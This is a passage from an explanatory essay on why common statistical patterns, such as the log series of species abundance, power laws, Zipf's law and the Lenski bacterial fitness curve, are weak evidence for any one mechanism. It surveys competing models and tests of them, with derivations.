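The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the maximum divided by $n^a$ approaches a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. If $a$ is below 1, this distribution has a finite mean, and the expected maximum grows in proportion to $n^a$. With $a=1/2$, it is about 18 for 100 draws and about 177 for 10,000. If $a$ is 1 or more, the expected maximum is infinite even for a single draw, so this rule does not apply.

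The maximum grows differently for other tails. If $\hat F(y)=e^{-y}$, dividing the tail probability by $n$ requires adding $\log n$ to $y$, so the maximum grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws. Taking four times as many draws adds about 1.4 to the expected maximum, whereas in the power-law case with $a=1/2$ it doubles the expected maximum. If the draws have an upper limit, the maximum approaches that limit. The limiting distribution of the rescaled maximum is the Fréchet for power-law tails, the Gumbel for exponential and similar tails, and the Weibull for many tails that end at a limit. If a rescaled maximum converges to any distribution, it is one of these three.

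Most of the detail disappears here too, but a maximum keeps only the way the upper tail of its draws falls, whereas a sum keeps the mean and variance of its contributions. With the tail $y^{-2}$, the chance that all 10,000 draws fall below 10 is about $e^{-100}$, so any rearrangement of the values below 10 would make no visible difference to the maximum. Frank applied the $n^a$ law to the bacterial fitness curve in the 2014 paper on generative models, treating beneficial mutations as the draws.

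### Neutral theory and the abundance of species

In most forests and plankton samples, a few species are very common and many are rare. Ecologists summarize this with the species abundance distribution, which gives the number of species that have one individual, two individuals and so on. *Measurement scale in maximum entropy models of species abundance* (Frank, 2010) cited a survey of 558 such distributions in which a lognormal or a curve called the log series usually fitted best. In the log series, the share of species with $n$ individuals is proportional to $\theta^n/n$, where $\theta$ is slightly below 1. If $\theta$ is 0.99, for every 1,000 species with one individual there are about 495 with two, 91 with ten and 4 with a hundred.

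One explanation is the neutral theory that the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book. It assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing, dying and migrating, so that species become common or rare purely by luck. In a simple version, each individual reproduces at rate $b$ and dies at a slightly higher rate $d$, and new species keep arriving with one individual each. Let $S_n$ be the expected number of species with $n$ individuals. In a steady state, as many species grow from $n$ to $n+1$ individuals as shrink from $n+1$ to $n$:

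$$b\,n\,S_n=d\,(n+1)\,S_{n+1}.$$

Each $S_{n+1}$ is therefore $\frac{b}{d}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$ times $S_n$, which makes $S_n$ proportional to $(b/d)^n/n$. This is the log series, with $\theta=b/d$.

According to *The effect of microbial selection on the occurrence-abundance patterns of microbiomes*, neutral models often predict the abundance patterns of communities as different as the rainforest of Barro Colorado Island in Panama and the microbes that live on a host. Yet Doncaster (2009) remarked in *Ecological Equivalence* that no ecologist believes species really are identical. Doncaster's explanation for the fit was that all species coexisting at equilibrium must have zero net growth, whatever their differences. For example, a short-lived species with many offspring and a long-lived species with few can both just replace themselves. In Doncaster's analysis, species with contrasting life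 histories produced the same kind of abundance patterns as identical species.

Pueyo, He and Zillio (2007), in *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity*, went further and assumed that every species differs fundamentally from every other. They asked what we should expect of a species if we don't know which one it is. In the north-western Mediterranean, a count of 100,000 algal cells would suggest a seawater sample of about 30 litres if the species was *Emiliania huxleyi*, but about 10,000 litres if it was *Pontosphaera discopora*. Without knowing the species, we can infer little about the volume from the count. Pueyo and colleagues therefore looked for a distribution that stays the same when the sampled volume changes, and found that the probability of $n$ individuals must be proportional to $1/n$. Each order of magnitude is then equally probable, so an abundance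 between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000.

The values of $1/n$ add up to infinity, so they can't be probabilities. Pueyo and colleagues added the constraint that the average abundance is finite. Maximizing entropy relative to $1/n$ under this constraint multiplies $1/n$ by $e^{-\lambda n}$, which again gives the log series, with $\theta=e^{-\lambda}$. They concluded that neutral models are only some of the plausible models that lead to this pattern.

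A match with the log series is weak evidence that species are equivalent, because the opposite assumption predicts the same curve. The ecologists Purves and Pacala made this point in the title of a 2005 paper: "neutral pattern does not imply neutral process".

The same holds for smaller areas, where the usual pattern is a lognormal with an excess of rare species. *Invariance in ecological pattern* (Frank and Bascompte, 2019) compares a neutral model that other ecologists had fitted to the Panama trees with a curve derived from three constraints, on the average abundance and on the mean and variance of log abundance. The two curves are almost indistinguishable, and each has three adjustable parameters.

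Neutral and non-neutral models differ in other respects. Under neutral theory, each species should drift through the whole range of abundances over time, while in Pueyo and colleagues' account each species has a typical abundance that depends on its ecology. A single census cannot show this difference. *Age-abundance relationships for neutral communities* (2015) shows that under neutral dynamics the abundance distribution also determines how a species' average age depends on its abundance, which offers another possible test. But a 2014 review by Matthews and Whittaker, *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution*, found that most research on neutral theory had looked only at the abundance distribution.

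### Where do the constraints come from?

The derivation by Pueyo and colleagues depends on the starting assumption that all orders of magnitude are equally probable. If we instead assume that all abundances are equally probable, and keep the same constraint on the average, maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution. Pueyo (2012), in *Comparison of two views of maximum entropy in biodiversity*, compared the log series with the exponential for a Mediterranean data set of about 112,000 diatoms (single-celled algae) from 107 species. The log series implies about 12 species with a single individual, and the exponential implies about 0.1.

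A common objection to maximum entropy is that the mechanism still enters the explanation, through the choice of constraints and of the scale on which all values count as equally probable. Modellers often make these choices after seeing the data, and some choice always reproduces the observed distribution. For any distribution $q(y)$, fixing the average of $-\log q(y)$ at its value under $q$ makes $q$ the distribution with the highest entropy. The same objection applies to Frank's invariances, because almost any distribution is exponential, and so invariant to shifts, on a suitably transformed scale.

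Pueyo directed the objection at Frank's 2010 paper, which treated all abundances as equally probable and then fixed the average of $y+b\log y$, where $y$ is the abundance and $b$ is fitted to the data. This yields a gamma distribution, which includes the log series as a special case and matches the observations well. But Pueyo considered the constraint ad hoc. Frank had discussed some ecological processes that might produce it, without explaining why so many different communities should share it.

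Frank answered by comparing maximum entropy to calculus, which nobody tests against data because it is a tool for working out what follows from assumptions. The comparison describes the method fairly, but by making it Frank concedes much of the objection. Newton needed a law of force as well as calculus to explain the orbits of the planets. Similarly, an explanation by maximum entropy needs a reason, independent of the observed curve, for fixing one average rather than another.

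Frank and Bascompte supplied such a reason for the log series. Births and deaths change a population in proportion to its size, so they treated the logarithm of abundance, $r=\log n$, as the scale on which random influences act. With average abundance as the only constraint, maximum entropy gives

$$k\,e^{-\lambda e^r}\,dr=k\,\frac{e^{-\lambda n}}{n}\,dn,$$

which is the continuous form of the log series. Mathematically, this is the derivation that Pueyo and colleagues had published twelve years earlier, since equal weight for equal steps in $\log n$ is the same as a weight of $1/n$. Pueyo and colleagues justified that weight by the lack of information about sample size, and Frank and Bascompte justified it by the way populations grow. Frank and Bascompte also conceded that maximum entropy gives no guidance about the proper scale or constraints. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would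 have found the right form for small areas without knowing the answer in advance.

The ecologist John Harte derived the log series differently. His theory treats all abundances as equally probable but adds a second constraint, on energy use. If a species has $n$ individuals that each use energy $\varepsilon$, the two constraints give a joint distribution proportional to $e^{-\lambda n}e^{-\lambda' n\varepsilon}$. Integrating over all values of $\varepsilon$ produces the missing factor of $1/n$. Sample size, population growth and energy use can therefore each explain the same curve, and we cannot tell from the curve which explanation is right.

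In *Remarks on the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Favretti (2017) criticized how Harte's theory applies the method and proposed an alternative that starts from the same prior knowledge but makes different predictions. Harte (2018) replied in *Maximum Entropy and Theory Construction* that theorists are free to define the basic elements of their theories, and that the resulting theory must ultimately be judged against observation.

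That test is possible only where a theory predicts something beyond the curve its constraints were chosen to match. Frank and Bascompte regard Harte's energy constraint as unnecessary, since one constraint is enough to produce the log series. But the energy constraint also yields predictions about energy use, which could turn out to be wrong. According to Frank and Bascompte, the abundance data match the log series very closely, while the energy data vary considerably depending on how energy is measured.

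## What can be concluded from a power law?

A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 2, doubling any value makes it a quarter as common. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, listed city populations, the intensity of solar flares and wars, citations of scientific papers and word frequencies among the quantities reputed to behave this way. These quantities vary far more than human height does. The tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, but New York had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town.

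A power law is weak evidence of a special cause, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. Scientists have often inferred such a cause because a wide range of values seems to need one. The data they use often fit some other curve equally well.

### Scale invariance

Suppose that files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, and that files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte. If the same holds at every size and for every ratio of sizes, the distribution has the same shape in any unit:

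$$p(bx)=g(b)\,p(x)\quad\text{for every } b.$$

Newman's proof that only a power law has this property takes three steps. Setting $x=1$ gives $g(b)=p(b)/p(1)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $b$ and then setting $b=1$ gives

$$x\,p'(x)=\frac{p'(1)}{p(1)}\,p(x).$$

If we write $-\alpha$ for the constant $p'(1)/p(1)$, the solution is $p(x)=p(1)\,x^{-\alpha}$.

This is the shift rule for the exponential distribution, applied to $\log x$. Multiplying $x$ by $b$ adds $\log b$ to $\log x$, so a power law in $x$ is an exponential in $\log x$. Conversely, every power law is scale-invariant. As with the invariances behind the exponential and the Gaussian, something must still make the process scale-invariant.

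The invariance can't be complete either. The total probability would be infinite if the law continued down to zero, so a real power law starts at some minimum, $x_{\min}$. It usually ends at some maximum too.

### Growth with and without competition

One simple way to get a power law is to combine two exponentials. Imagine savings accounts that all start with one pound and grow continuously at 5 per cent a year, while owners close them at random at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The balance exceeds $X$ at closure if the account has lasted longer than $(\ln X)/0.05$ years, and the probability of this is

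$$P(x>X)=e^{-0.1\,(\ln X)/0.05}=X^{-2}.$$

A quarter of the accounts double before they close, and a sixteenth quadruple, so the share that reaches a given multiple of the starting size falls as the inverse square of that multiple. The density falls one power faster, so $\alpha$ is 3. In general, a growth rate $b$ and a closure rate $a$ give $\alpha=1+a/b$. The accounts produce this power law without influencing one another. Newman reports that Reed and Hughes suggested variations on this argument may explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups.

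Under preferential attachment, by contrast, items compete for new additions, and those that already have more gain more. Frank described a model of this kind that Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 for the words in a text. Each further word is new with probability $p$. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to how often each has already occurred. Let $c_k t$ be the number of different words that have occurred $k$ times in a text of $t$ words. In the long run $c_k$ settles down, and the words that enter and leave this group must satisfy

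$$c_k=(1-p)\left[(k-1)\,c_{k-1}-k\,c_k\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c_k}{c_{k-1}}=\frac{k-1}{k+1/(1-p)}.$$

For large $k$ the ratio is close to $1-\alpha/k$, where $\alpha=1+1/(1-p)$, as it is for a power law with exponent $\alpha$. If one word in ten is new, the exponent is about 2.1.

The statistician Udny Yule had used an equivalent process in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera contain many species and most contain few. In Yule's version, species split at random, and occasionally a split starts a new genus. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so the model predicts an exponent of 2.5, and the measured exponent was 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman still thought the agreement was most likely a coincidence, because the model leaves out extinction.

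In later versions of the theory, modellers can adjust a constant to match any exponent above 2, so a match with the exponent alone hardly tests the theory. New papers have no citations, so under strict proportionality they would never receive any. Modellers therefore add a constant $c$ to every paper's count, which makes the exponent $2+c/m$, where $m$ is the average number of citations per paper. Citations have an exponent of about 3, which requires $c$ to be about 8.6, the same as $m$. Links to web sites have an exponent of about 2.2, which requires $c$ to be about $0.2m$. Newman found no very good reason for the values that modellers had assumed.

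### Zipf's law and the typing monkey

The linguist George Zipf stated a power law in terms of ranks, in which the $r$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r$. A word's rank is the number of words at least as frequent as itself, so a rank exponent of 1 corresponds to $\alpha=2$.

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, pointed out that a monkey at a typewriter would follow Zipf's law about as well as people do. The monkey hits the space bar with a probability of 0.18, but never twice in a row, and otherwise hits one of 26 letters at random. A particular word of $i$ letters then has the probability

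$$P_i=\frac{0.18\times 0.82^{\,i-1}}{26^{\,i}}.$$

Each extra letter makes a particular word about 32 times rarer, but it also makes the number of possible words 26 times larger. The typical rank of an $i$-letter word therefore grows in proportion to $26^i$. Replacing $i$ by $\log r/\log 26$ gives a probability proportional to $r^{-d}$, with

$$d=1-\frac{\log 0.82}{\log 26}\approx 1.06.$$

Two exponentials combine to make a power law here, as they did with the savings accounts. Miller concluded that there was nothing very amazing about Zipf's law in human language.

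The match is worse than the exponent suggests. Newman plotted the number of different words of each length in *Moby Dick* and found nothing like the exponential increase that the argument depends on. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared ten English texts, from *Hamlet* to *Ulysses*, with random texts of the same number of words. They measured vocabulary size and the mean and standard deviation of the ranks. In some versions of the random texts all letters were equally likely, and in others the letters had the frequencies of the real text. On every measure and in every version, the real text lay at least 36 standard deviations from the random ones.

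Random typing with equally likely letters also gives a rank plot with steps, because all words of the same length have the same probability. A curve through the middle of the steps has the right slope, but the full word counts differ from those of real text. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg acknowledged that settings they had not tried might fit better. Their result rules out only the tested versions of one trivial explanation, so it doesn't show that Zipf's law has a deep cause.

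### Zipf's law from a variable that nobody recorded

Suppose an experimenter records 100 neurons and notes which fire in each short interval. Each combination of firing and silent neurons is a state, and in some recordings the frequencies of the states follow Zipf's law. Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, called the law "a signature of criticality". A critical system is at the border between two kinds of collective behaviour, which normally requires interactions of just the right strength.

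Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, obtained the same law from units that do not interact. The units only have to respond to something that the analyst has left out, such as the changing brightness of a film. To see why, let each of $N$ neurons fire independently with the same probability $q$, and let $q$ vary from moment to moment, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. One particular state with $k$ neurons firing then has the probability

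$$\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{N-k}\,dq=\frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of states with $k$ neurons firing, so a state's probability is inversely proportional to the number of states with the same $k$. This number also largely determines the state's rank $r$, which makes the probability roughly proportional to $1/r$. With 100 neurons, the probability multiplied by the rank stays between 0.02 and 0.12 for the last-ranked state in each group of equally probable states, while the rank goes from 2 to about $10^{30}$. If $q$ were always one half, all states would be equally probable and there would be no Zipf's law.

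Zipf's law can also arise when the hidden variable has a different distribution. When Schwab and colleagues drew the variable from a bell curve, the law held for standard deviations from 1 to 100 but failed at 0.1. It also appeared in simulations where the units differed from one another or interacted. A single motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly produced firing patterns over time that came close to Zipf's law, as did a simulated neuron given the same stimulus.

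*Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) examined simple mean-field critical models, in which units influence one another through a common average. Fluctuations in these models are too small to produce an observable Zipf's law, except perhaps among the rarest states. Zipf's law is therefore evidence for a hidden variable over a critical model of this kind, which reverses the original inference.

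Frank (2019), in *The common patterns of abundance*, derived Zipf's law without assuming a specific mechanism. If abundances start at 1 and have a density proportional to $n^{-(1+\lambda)}$, their average is $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. An average of 100 therefore requires $\lambda$ to be about 1.01, so any power law with a large but finite average is close to Zipf's law. This argument explains the exponent but assumes the power law. Frank's general formula has another parameter, which gives Zipf's law when it is close to 0 and the log series of species abundance when it is 1, but the formula does not explain why word frequencies should have one value and species abundances the other.

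Many more processes produce power laws, including fragmentation and avalanches in sandpile models. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) suggests that power laws may be so common "because many roads lead to them". If so, Bayes' rule implies that a model's ability to produce a power law is only weak evidence for that model.

### Do the data follow a power law at all?

The usual evidence for a power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but fitting that line can give a badly wrong exponent. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. They fitted a straight line to an ordinary histogram of the numbers on logarithmic axes and got an exponent of about 1.4. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of $\ln(x/x_{\min})$ over the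 values above the minimum, was 2.50.

An accurate exponent doesn't show that the data follow a power law. To test whether they do, Clauset and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law. They then generated artificial data sets from the fitted law, fitted a power law to each in the same way, and counted how often the gap was larger than in the real data. If this happened in no more than 10 per cent of cases, they rejected the power law. Finally, they compared the power law's likelihood with those of other distributions, such as the lognormal.

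They applied the method to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the first test. The seven failures included the intensities of Californian earthquakes, the wealth of the richest Americans and the sizes of wildfires. When they also considered the alternatives, the power law was truly convincing only for the word counts in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law had failed for that one too.

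The slope of a lognormal density on logarithmic axes shows why it is such a good imitation:

$$\frac{d\ln p}{d\ln x}=-1-\frac{\ln x-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$. If $\sigma$ is 2, the slope steepens by only about 0.6 over a tenfold increase in $x$, and random scatter in the tail easily hides such a gentle bend. In Clauset and colleagues' simulations, samples of 100 or fewer could not rule out a power law even when the numbers came from a lognormal or an exponential.

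A network engineer may only need to know that very large files are fairly common. But the difference between the two curves can matter greatly to someone who wants to infer a mechanism or predict earthquakes larger than any on record.

### How common are scale-free networks?

In a network, the degree of a node is the number of links it has. Many researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law, and some use the same word for a network that grew by preferential attachment. This double meaning makes it easy to mistake evidence of a power law for evidence of preferential attachment.

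*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested the pattern on 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information. Many of these contained several graphs, such as snapshots from different dates. In the preprint, 4 per cent of the data sets met the strictest criterion, which required an exponent between 2 and 3, a plausible power law in at least 90 per cent of the graphs, and, in at least 95 per cent of them, no alternative distribution that fit better. The loosest criterion required only that no alternative fit better in at least half of the graphs, and 52 per cent of the data sets met it. A network can meet this criterion even if the power law fits badly.

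Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied in 2019 that scale-free networks are not rare. According to *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), Voitalov's group reached this conclusion by allowing nodes with few links to depart from a pure power law. This changes the hypothesis as well as the test, because a distribution that only approaches a power law at very large degrees can have almost any shape at smaller degrees, and no finite network shows the limit.

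*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* also objects that standard maximum-likelihood tests can reject a true power law if the degrees of linked nodes are correlated. Its own test uses the fact that a finite network must have a largest degree. If only the network's limited size makes the power law break off, smaller random samples of the nodes should give the same curve after rescaling. Many of the networks passed this test.

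Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely a distribution must follow a power law to count as one. A network could meet both sides' criteria and still not have grown by preferential attachment. Broido and Clauset regard degree distributions as weak evidence of the mechanism, because a network's degrees only modestly constrain the rest of its structure.

### Neuronal avalanches

In 2003, the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that activity in slices of rat cortex comes in bursts, or avalanches, whose sizes follow a power law with an exponent near 1.5. A simple model of a critical point predicts this value. Suppose that each active neuron triggers either two others or none, with equal probability. If we process the active neurons one at a time, the number still waiting goes up or down by one at each step, and the avalanche ends when it reaches zero. The size of an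 avalanche is then the time that a random walk takes to hit zero. Newman derives the closely related probability that a walk first returns to its starting point after $2n$ steps:

$$f_{2n}=\frac{\binom{2n}{n}}{(2n-1)\,2^{2n}},$$

which falls as $n^{-3/2}$ when $n$ is large.

If each neuron triggered fewer than one other on average, very large avalanches would be exponentially rare. If it triggered more than one, some avalanches would spread without limit. Only an average of exactly one gives a pure power law, so many researchers take the power law as evidence that the brain operates near this critical point.

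But the same calculation applies to any signal that wanders up and down at random. How long the signal stays above a threshold each time also follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, up to the time it takes to drift back to its average, even if no neuron triggers another. In *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?* (2009), Touboul and Destexhe found near-straight lines on logarithmic axes for both brain recordings and artificial random signals, but these apparent power laws failed stricter tests. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015), they obtained power-law avalanches from model networks away from any critical point. The power laws remained when they replaced the interacting neurons with independent random units.

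A common answer is that a critical system must satisfy several power laws at once. If avalanche sizes have the exponent $\tau$, durations have the exponent $\alpha$, and the average size grows as duration to the power $\gamma$, theory requires

$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\tau-1}=\gamma.$$

The branching model satisfies the relation, with $\tau=1.5$, $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=2$. The wandering signal does too, with $\tau=4/3$, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\gamma=1.5$, if we take the area above the threshold as the size of a burst. The relation holds whenever a burst's duration largely determines its size, because the distribution of sizes then follows from the distribution of durations. The values of the exponents are more informative than the relation, since they differ between these two models, but they would not exclude every other process without a critical point.

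### Data that separate the explanations

If a hidden variable causes Zipf's law, the law should weaken or disappear once the variable is held fixed. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, tested this in three kinds of data, including word frequencies and neural recordings. Words as a whole follow Zipf's law, but individual parts of speech do not, except perhaps verbs. Mixing a few common conjunctions with many mostly rare nouns, for example, produces the wide range of frequencies that the law requires. Differences between the parts of speech accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of word frequency. In recordings from 30 cells of a mouse retina, the law held less well within any single interval after a flash of light than over the whole recording.

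The explanation can be tested, and it largely failed in the third case. Zebrafish antibody sequences vary in length, which made length a natural candidate for the hidden variable. But the sequences followed Zipf's law at every length, and length accounted for less than half of the variance in 12 of the 14 fish. Aitchison and colleagues pointed to another study in which random growth and decay explained the antibodies well. For cases where the investigator can control the variable, Schwab and colleagues proposed narrowing the range of the stimulus to see whether the law disappears.

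To test for preferential attachment in a network, an investigator can measure how fast nodes gain links. A heavy tail is not enough evidence, because *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that preferential growth is not the only source of heavy-tailed distributions. With records from two dates, the investigator can compare nodes that began with 10 links to nodes that began with 100. Simple preferential attachment predicts that the latter will gain ten times as many links per node, on average. If they gained only three times as many, the rate would grow roughly as the square root of the number of links, and attachment at that rate would not produce a power law.

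A tenfold difference would be harder to interpret. Suppose that each paper has a fixed appeal $\lambda$, the number of citations it attracts in an average year, and that earlier citations make no difference. Suppose also that appeal is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, so that its prior is proportional to $1/\lambda$. For a paper with $k$ citations after $T$ years, the expected appeal is

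$$E(\lambda\mid k)=\frac{\int \lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\frac{k}{T}.$$

Papers with 100 citations will therefore gain ten times as many citations next year as papers of the same age with 10, just as they would if citations attracted further citations. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding links to randomly chosen web pages. The added links don't change the pages' appeal, so the pages should gain further links faster than before only if links attract links.

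## What did 50,000 generations of bacteria reveal about slowing adaptation?

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor, and they have evolved in the laboratory ever since. Their fitness rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In 2014 Frank used this smooth curve as an example of a pattern that reveals little about its cause. Several very different models reproduce the curve, but some of them can't also account for the number of mutations in the bacteria.

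Each day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of every culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out, then stop growing until the next transfer. Now and then a mutation makes a cell grow faster, and its descendants may take over the flask. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can thaw years later and compete against the ancestor.

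If the ancestor grows from $A_0$ to $A_1$ cells during a competition and the evolved population from $B_0$ to $B_1$, the relative fitness of the evolved population is

$$w=\frac{\ln(B_1/B_0)}{\ln(A_1/A_0)}.$$

For example, if the ancestor multiplies 21-fold while the evolved population multiplies 177-fold, $w$ is 1.7, because the evolved bacteria went through 1.7 times as many doublings as the ancestor in the same flask.

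### A power law or a curve with a ceiling?

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski published the fitness measurements for the first 50,000 generations in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013). They found that average fitness closely followed

$$w=(1+bt)^a,$$

where $t$ is the number of generations, $a$ is about 0.095 and $b$ is about 0.005. This gives a fitness of 1.46 at generation 10,000 and 1.70 at generation 50,000. The curve has no ceiling, but once $bt$ is large, fitness rises by a further 10 per cent only by the time the experiment is about 2.7 times as old.

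Biologists had often assumed that a population in a constant environment would eventually run out of improvements. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski therefore compared the power law with a hyperbola that levels off at an average fitness of 1.70. The power law correlated with average fitness at 0.986 and the hyperbola at 0.969. The odds in favour of the power law were about 30 million to one under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to compare fitted models.

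The odds look more decisive than the correlations because a small difference in fit adds up over hundreds of measurements. Fink and Manhart (2026) pointed out in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that the 2013 paper had fitted both curves to the separate populations but calculated the correlations against the average across populations, which hides much of the scatter. When they used the separate populations for both steps, with a slightly different power law, the correlations fell to 0.837 and 0.826. With 500 independent measurements, even this gap would give odds of nearly 5 million to one. But repeated measurements of the same population are not fully independent, so such odds overstate the evidence.

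Forecasts provide better evidence against the ceiling. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted later fitness, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then reported more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9 per cent from the power law and 1.3 per cent from the hyperbola.

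But these results favour one curve over another, not one mechanism over another.

### Different routes to the same slowdown

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski explained the curve by diminishing returns, meaning that a beneficial mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Their model also included clonal interference, in which descendants of different beneficial mutants compete in the same flask and some beneficial mutations are outcompeted by better ones.

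The role of diminishing returns is easiest to see without the competition. Suppose that a typical new beneficial mutation raises fitness by a proportion $s$, and that $s$ falls as $w^{-g}$ when fitness rises. Most new mutants die out by chance while they are still rare, and the probability that one survives to take over is proportional to $s$. Fitness therefore grows at a proportional rate of $s$ times $s$:

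$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{dw}{dt}=C\,w^{-2g},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=(1+2gCt)^{1/(2g)}.$$

An exponent of 0.095 requires $g$ to be about 5.3, so when fitness reaches 1.5, a typical beneficial mutation gives only about 12 per cent of the proportional gain it would have given at the start. In the full model, clonal interference changes the constant that multiplies time but leaves the exponent at $1/(2g)$.

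The model also predicted that populations with higher mutation rates would improve faster. Several of the twelve had evolved higher rates, and their fitness did rise faster. However, most models in which adaptation has to wait for new mutations would predict this too.

Frank derived the same curve without specifying how one mutation affects another, using extreme value theory's rule that the largest of $n$ draws grows as $n^a$. Here, current fitness is the value of the best mutant so far, and $n$ is the number of mutants that could have taken over. If these candidates arrive at a steady rate and $n=1$ at the start, so that fitness starts at 1, then $n=1+bt$ and $w=(1+bt)^a$. The starting number doesn't affect the curve. If the ancestor was already the best of a million candidates, a million times as many later candidates would produce the same relative fitness.

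A third explanation involves the daily routine. González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues (2015), in *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment*, assumed that every successful mutation adds the same amount $\rho$ to the growth rate $r$. They also assumed that mutations are rare enough for each to take over or die out before the next appears, which excludes clonal interference. Each day's growth ends when the population has multiplied a hundredfold, so it lasts for a time $(\ln 100)/r$. A mutant's advantage over the day is therefore about

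$$\rho\times\frac{\ln 100}{r},$$

which shrinks as the population gets faster. If the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 per hour, the glucose lasts about 4.6 hours, and a mutant that adds 0.05 per hour ends the day with a 26 per cent lead. If the population already grows at 1.5 per hour, the glucose lasts about 3.1 hours, and the same mutant gains only 17 per cent.

A mutation's chance of taking over is proportional to this advantage, and each mutation that takes over adds $\rho$ to $r$, so $r$ increases at a rate proportional to $1/r$. Then $r^2$ grows linearly with time, and relative fitness follows $w=\sqrt{1+ct}$. This is a power law with diminishing returns, even though no mutation changes another's effect on the growth rate.

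The exponent of one half is much larger than the observed 0.095, so the shorter growing period can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the amount each mutation adds to the growth rate also shrinks, as $r^{-q}$. The same steps then give an exponent of $1/(2+2q)$, and matching the data requires $q$ to be about 4.3. In the earlier model, $g=1+q$, so the daily routine accounts for 1 of the 5.3 and the biology of the mutations for the rest. The fitness curve determines only the total, just as the kitchen scale determines only $a+b$. We can divide the total here because we know how the experimenters feed the bacteria. *Modelling and simulating Lenski’s long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) models both the growth within each day and diminishing returns.

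The curve also appears in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In a doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) found that fitness in Avida followed a power law in both the simplest and the most complex environments. Wiser suggests that this may be a general feature of evolving systems, as we would expect from Frank's argument. If so, the curve is poor evidence for anything particular to *E. coli*.

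Still, not every plausible model produces it. In *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* (2024), Boffi, Guo and colleagues simulated bacteria with 1,000 genes, each of which interacted with about 5 per cent of the others. A gene's effect on fitness had a fixed part and a part that depended on its partners, both drawn at random. The populations climbed towards a fitness peak, and at late times their distance from it fell roughly as $t^{-c}$. With rare mutations, $c$ was 2 when genes did not interact and 0.5 when only the interactions mattered. Interactions therefore slowed adaptation, but never enough to match Lenski's populations, even with clonal interference. Boffi and colleagues suggested that interactions in real bacteria might have more structure than random pairs.

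### Counting mutations

In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Good and Desai (2014) tested several explanations against a second kind of data. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others the organism carries. Good and Desai used the six populations that had complete records and had not evolved a high mutation rate.

They measured fitness as $X$, the evolved population's growth advantage over the ancestor per generation on a logarithmic scale. The average followed

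$$X(t)=X_c\ln\left(1+\frac{v_0t}{X_c}\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the initial rate of improvement and $X_c$ controls how soon it slows. This has the same form as the logarithm of the power law for $w$. For each model they simulated many evolving populations, allowed for measurement error, and calculated how well the results agreed with the observed averages.

In the first model, mutations do not interact. The ancestor can improve at $L$ sites in its genome, and a mutation at a given site adds a fixed amount $s$ to fitness, whatever other mutations are present. Each improvement is available only once. Larger improvements are more likely to take over early, so adaptation slows as the population is left with smaller ones.

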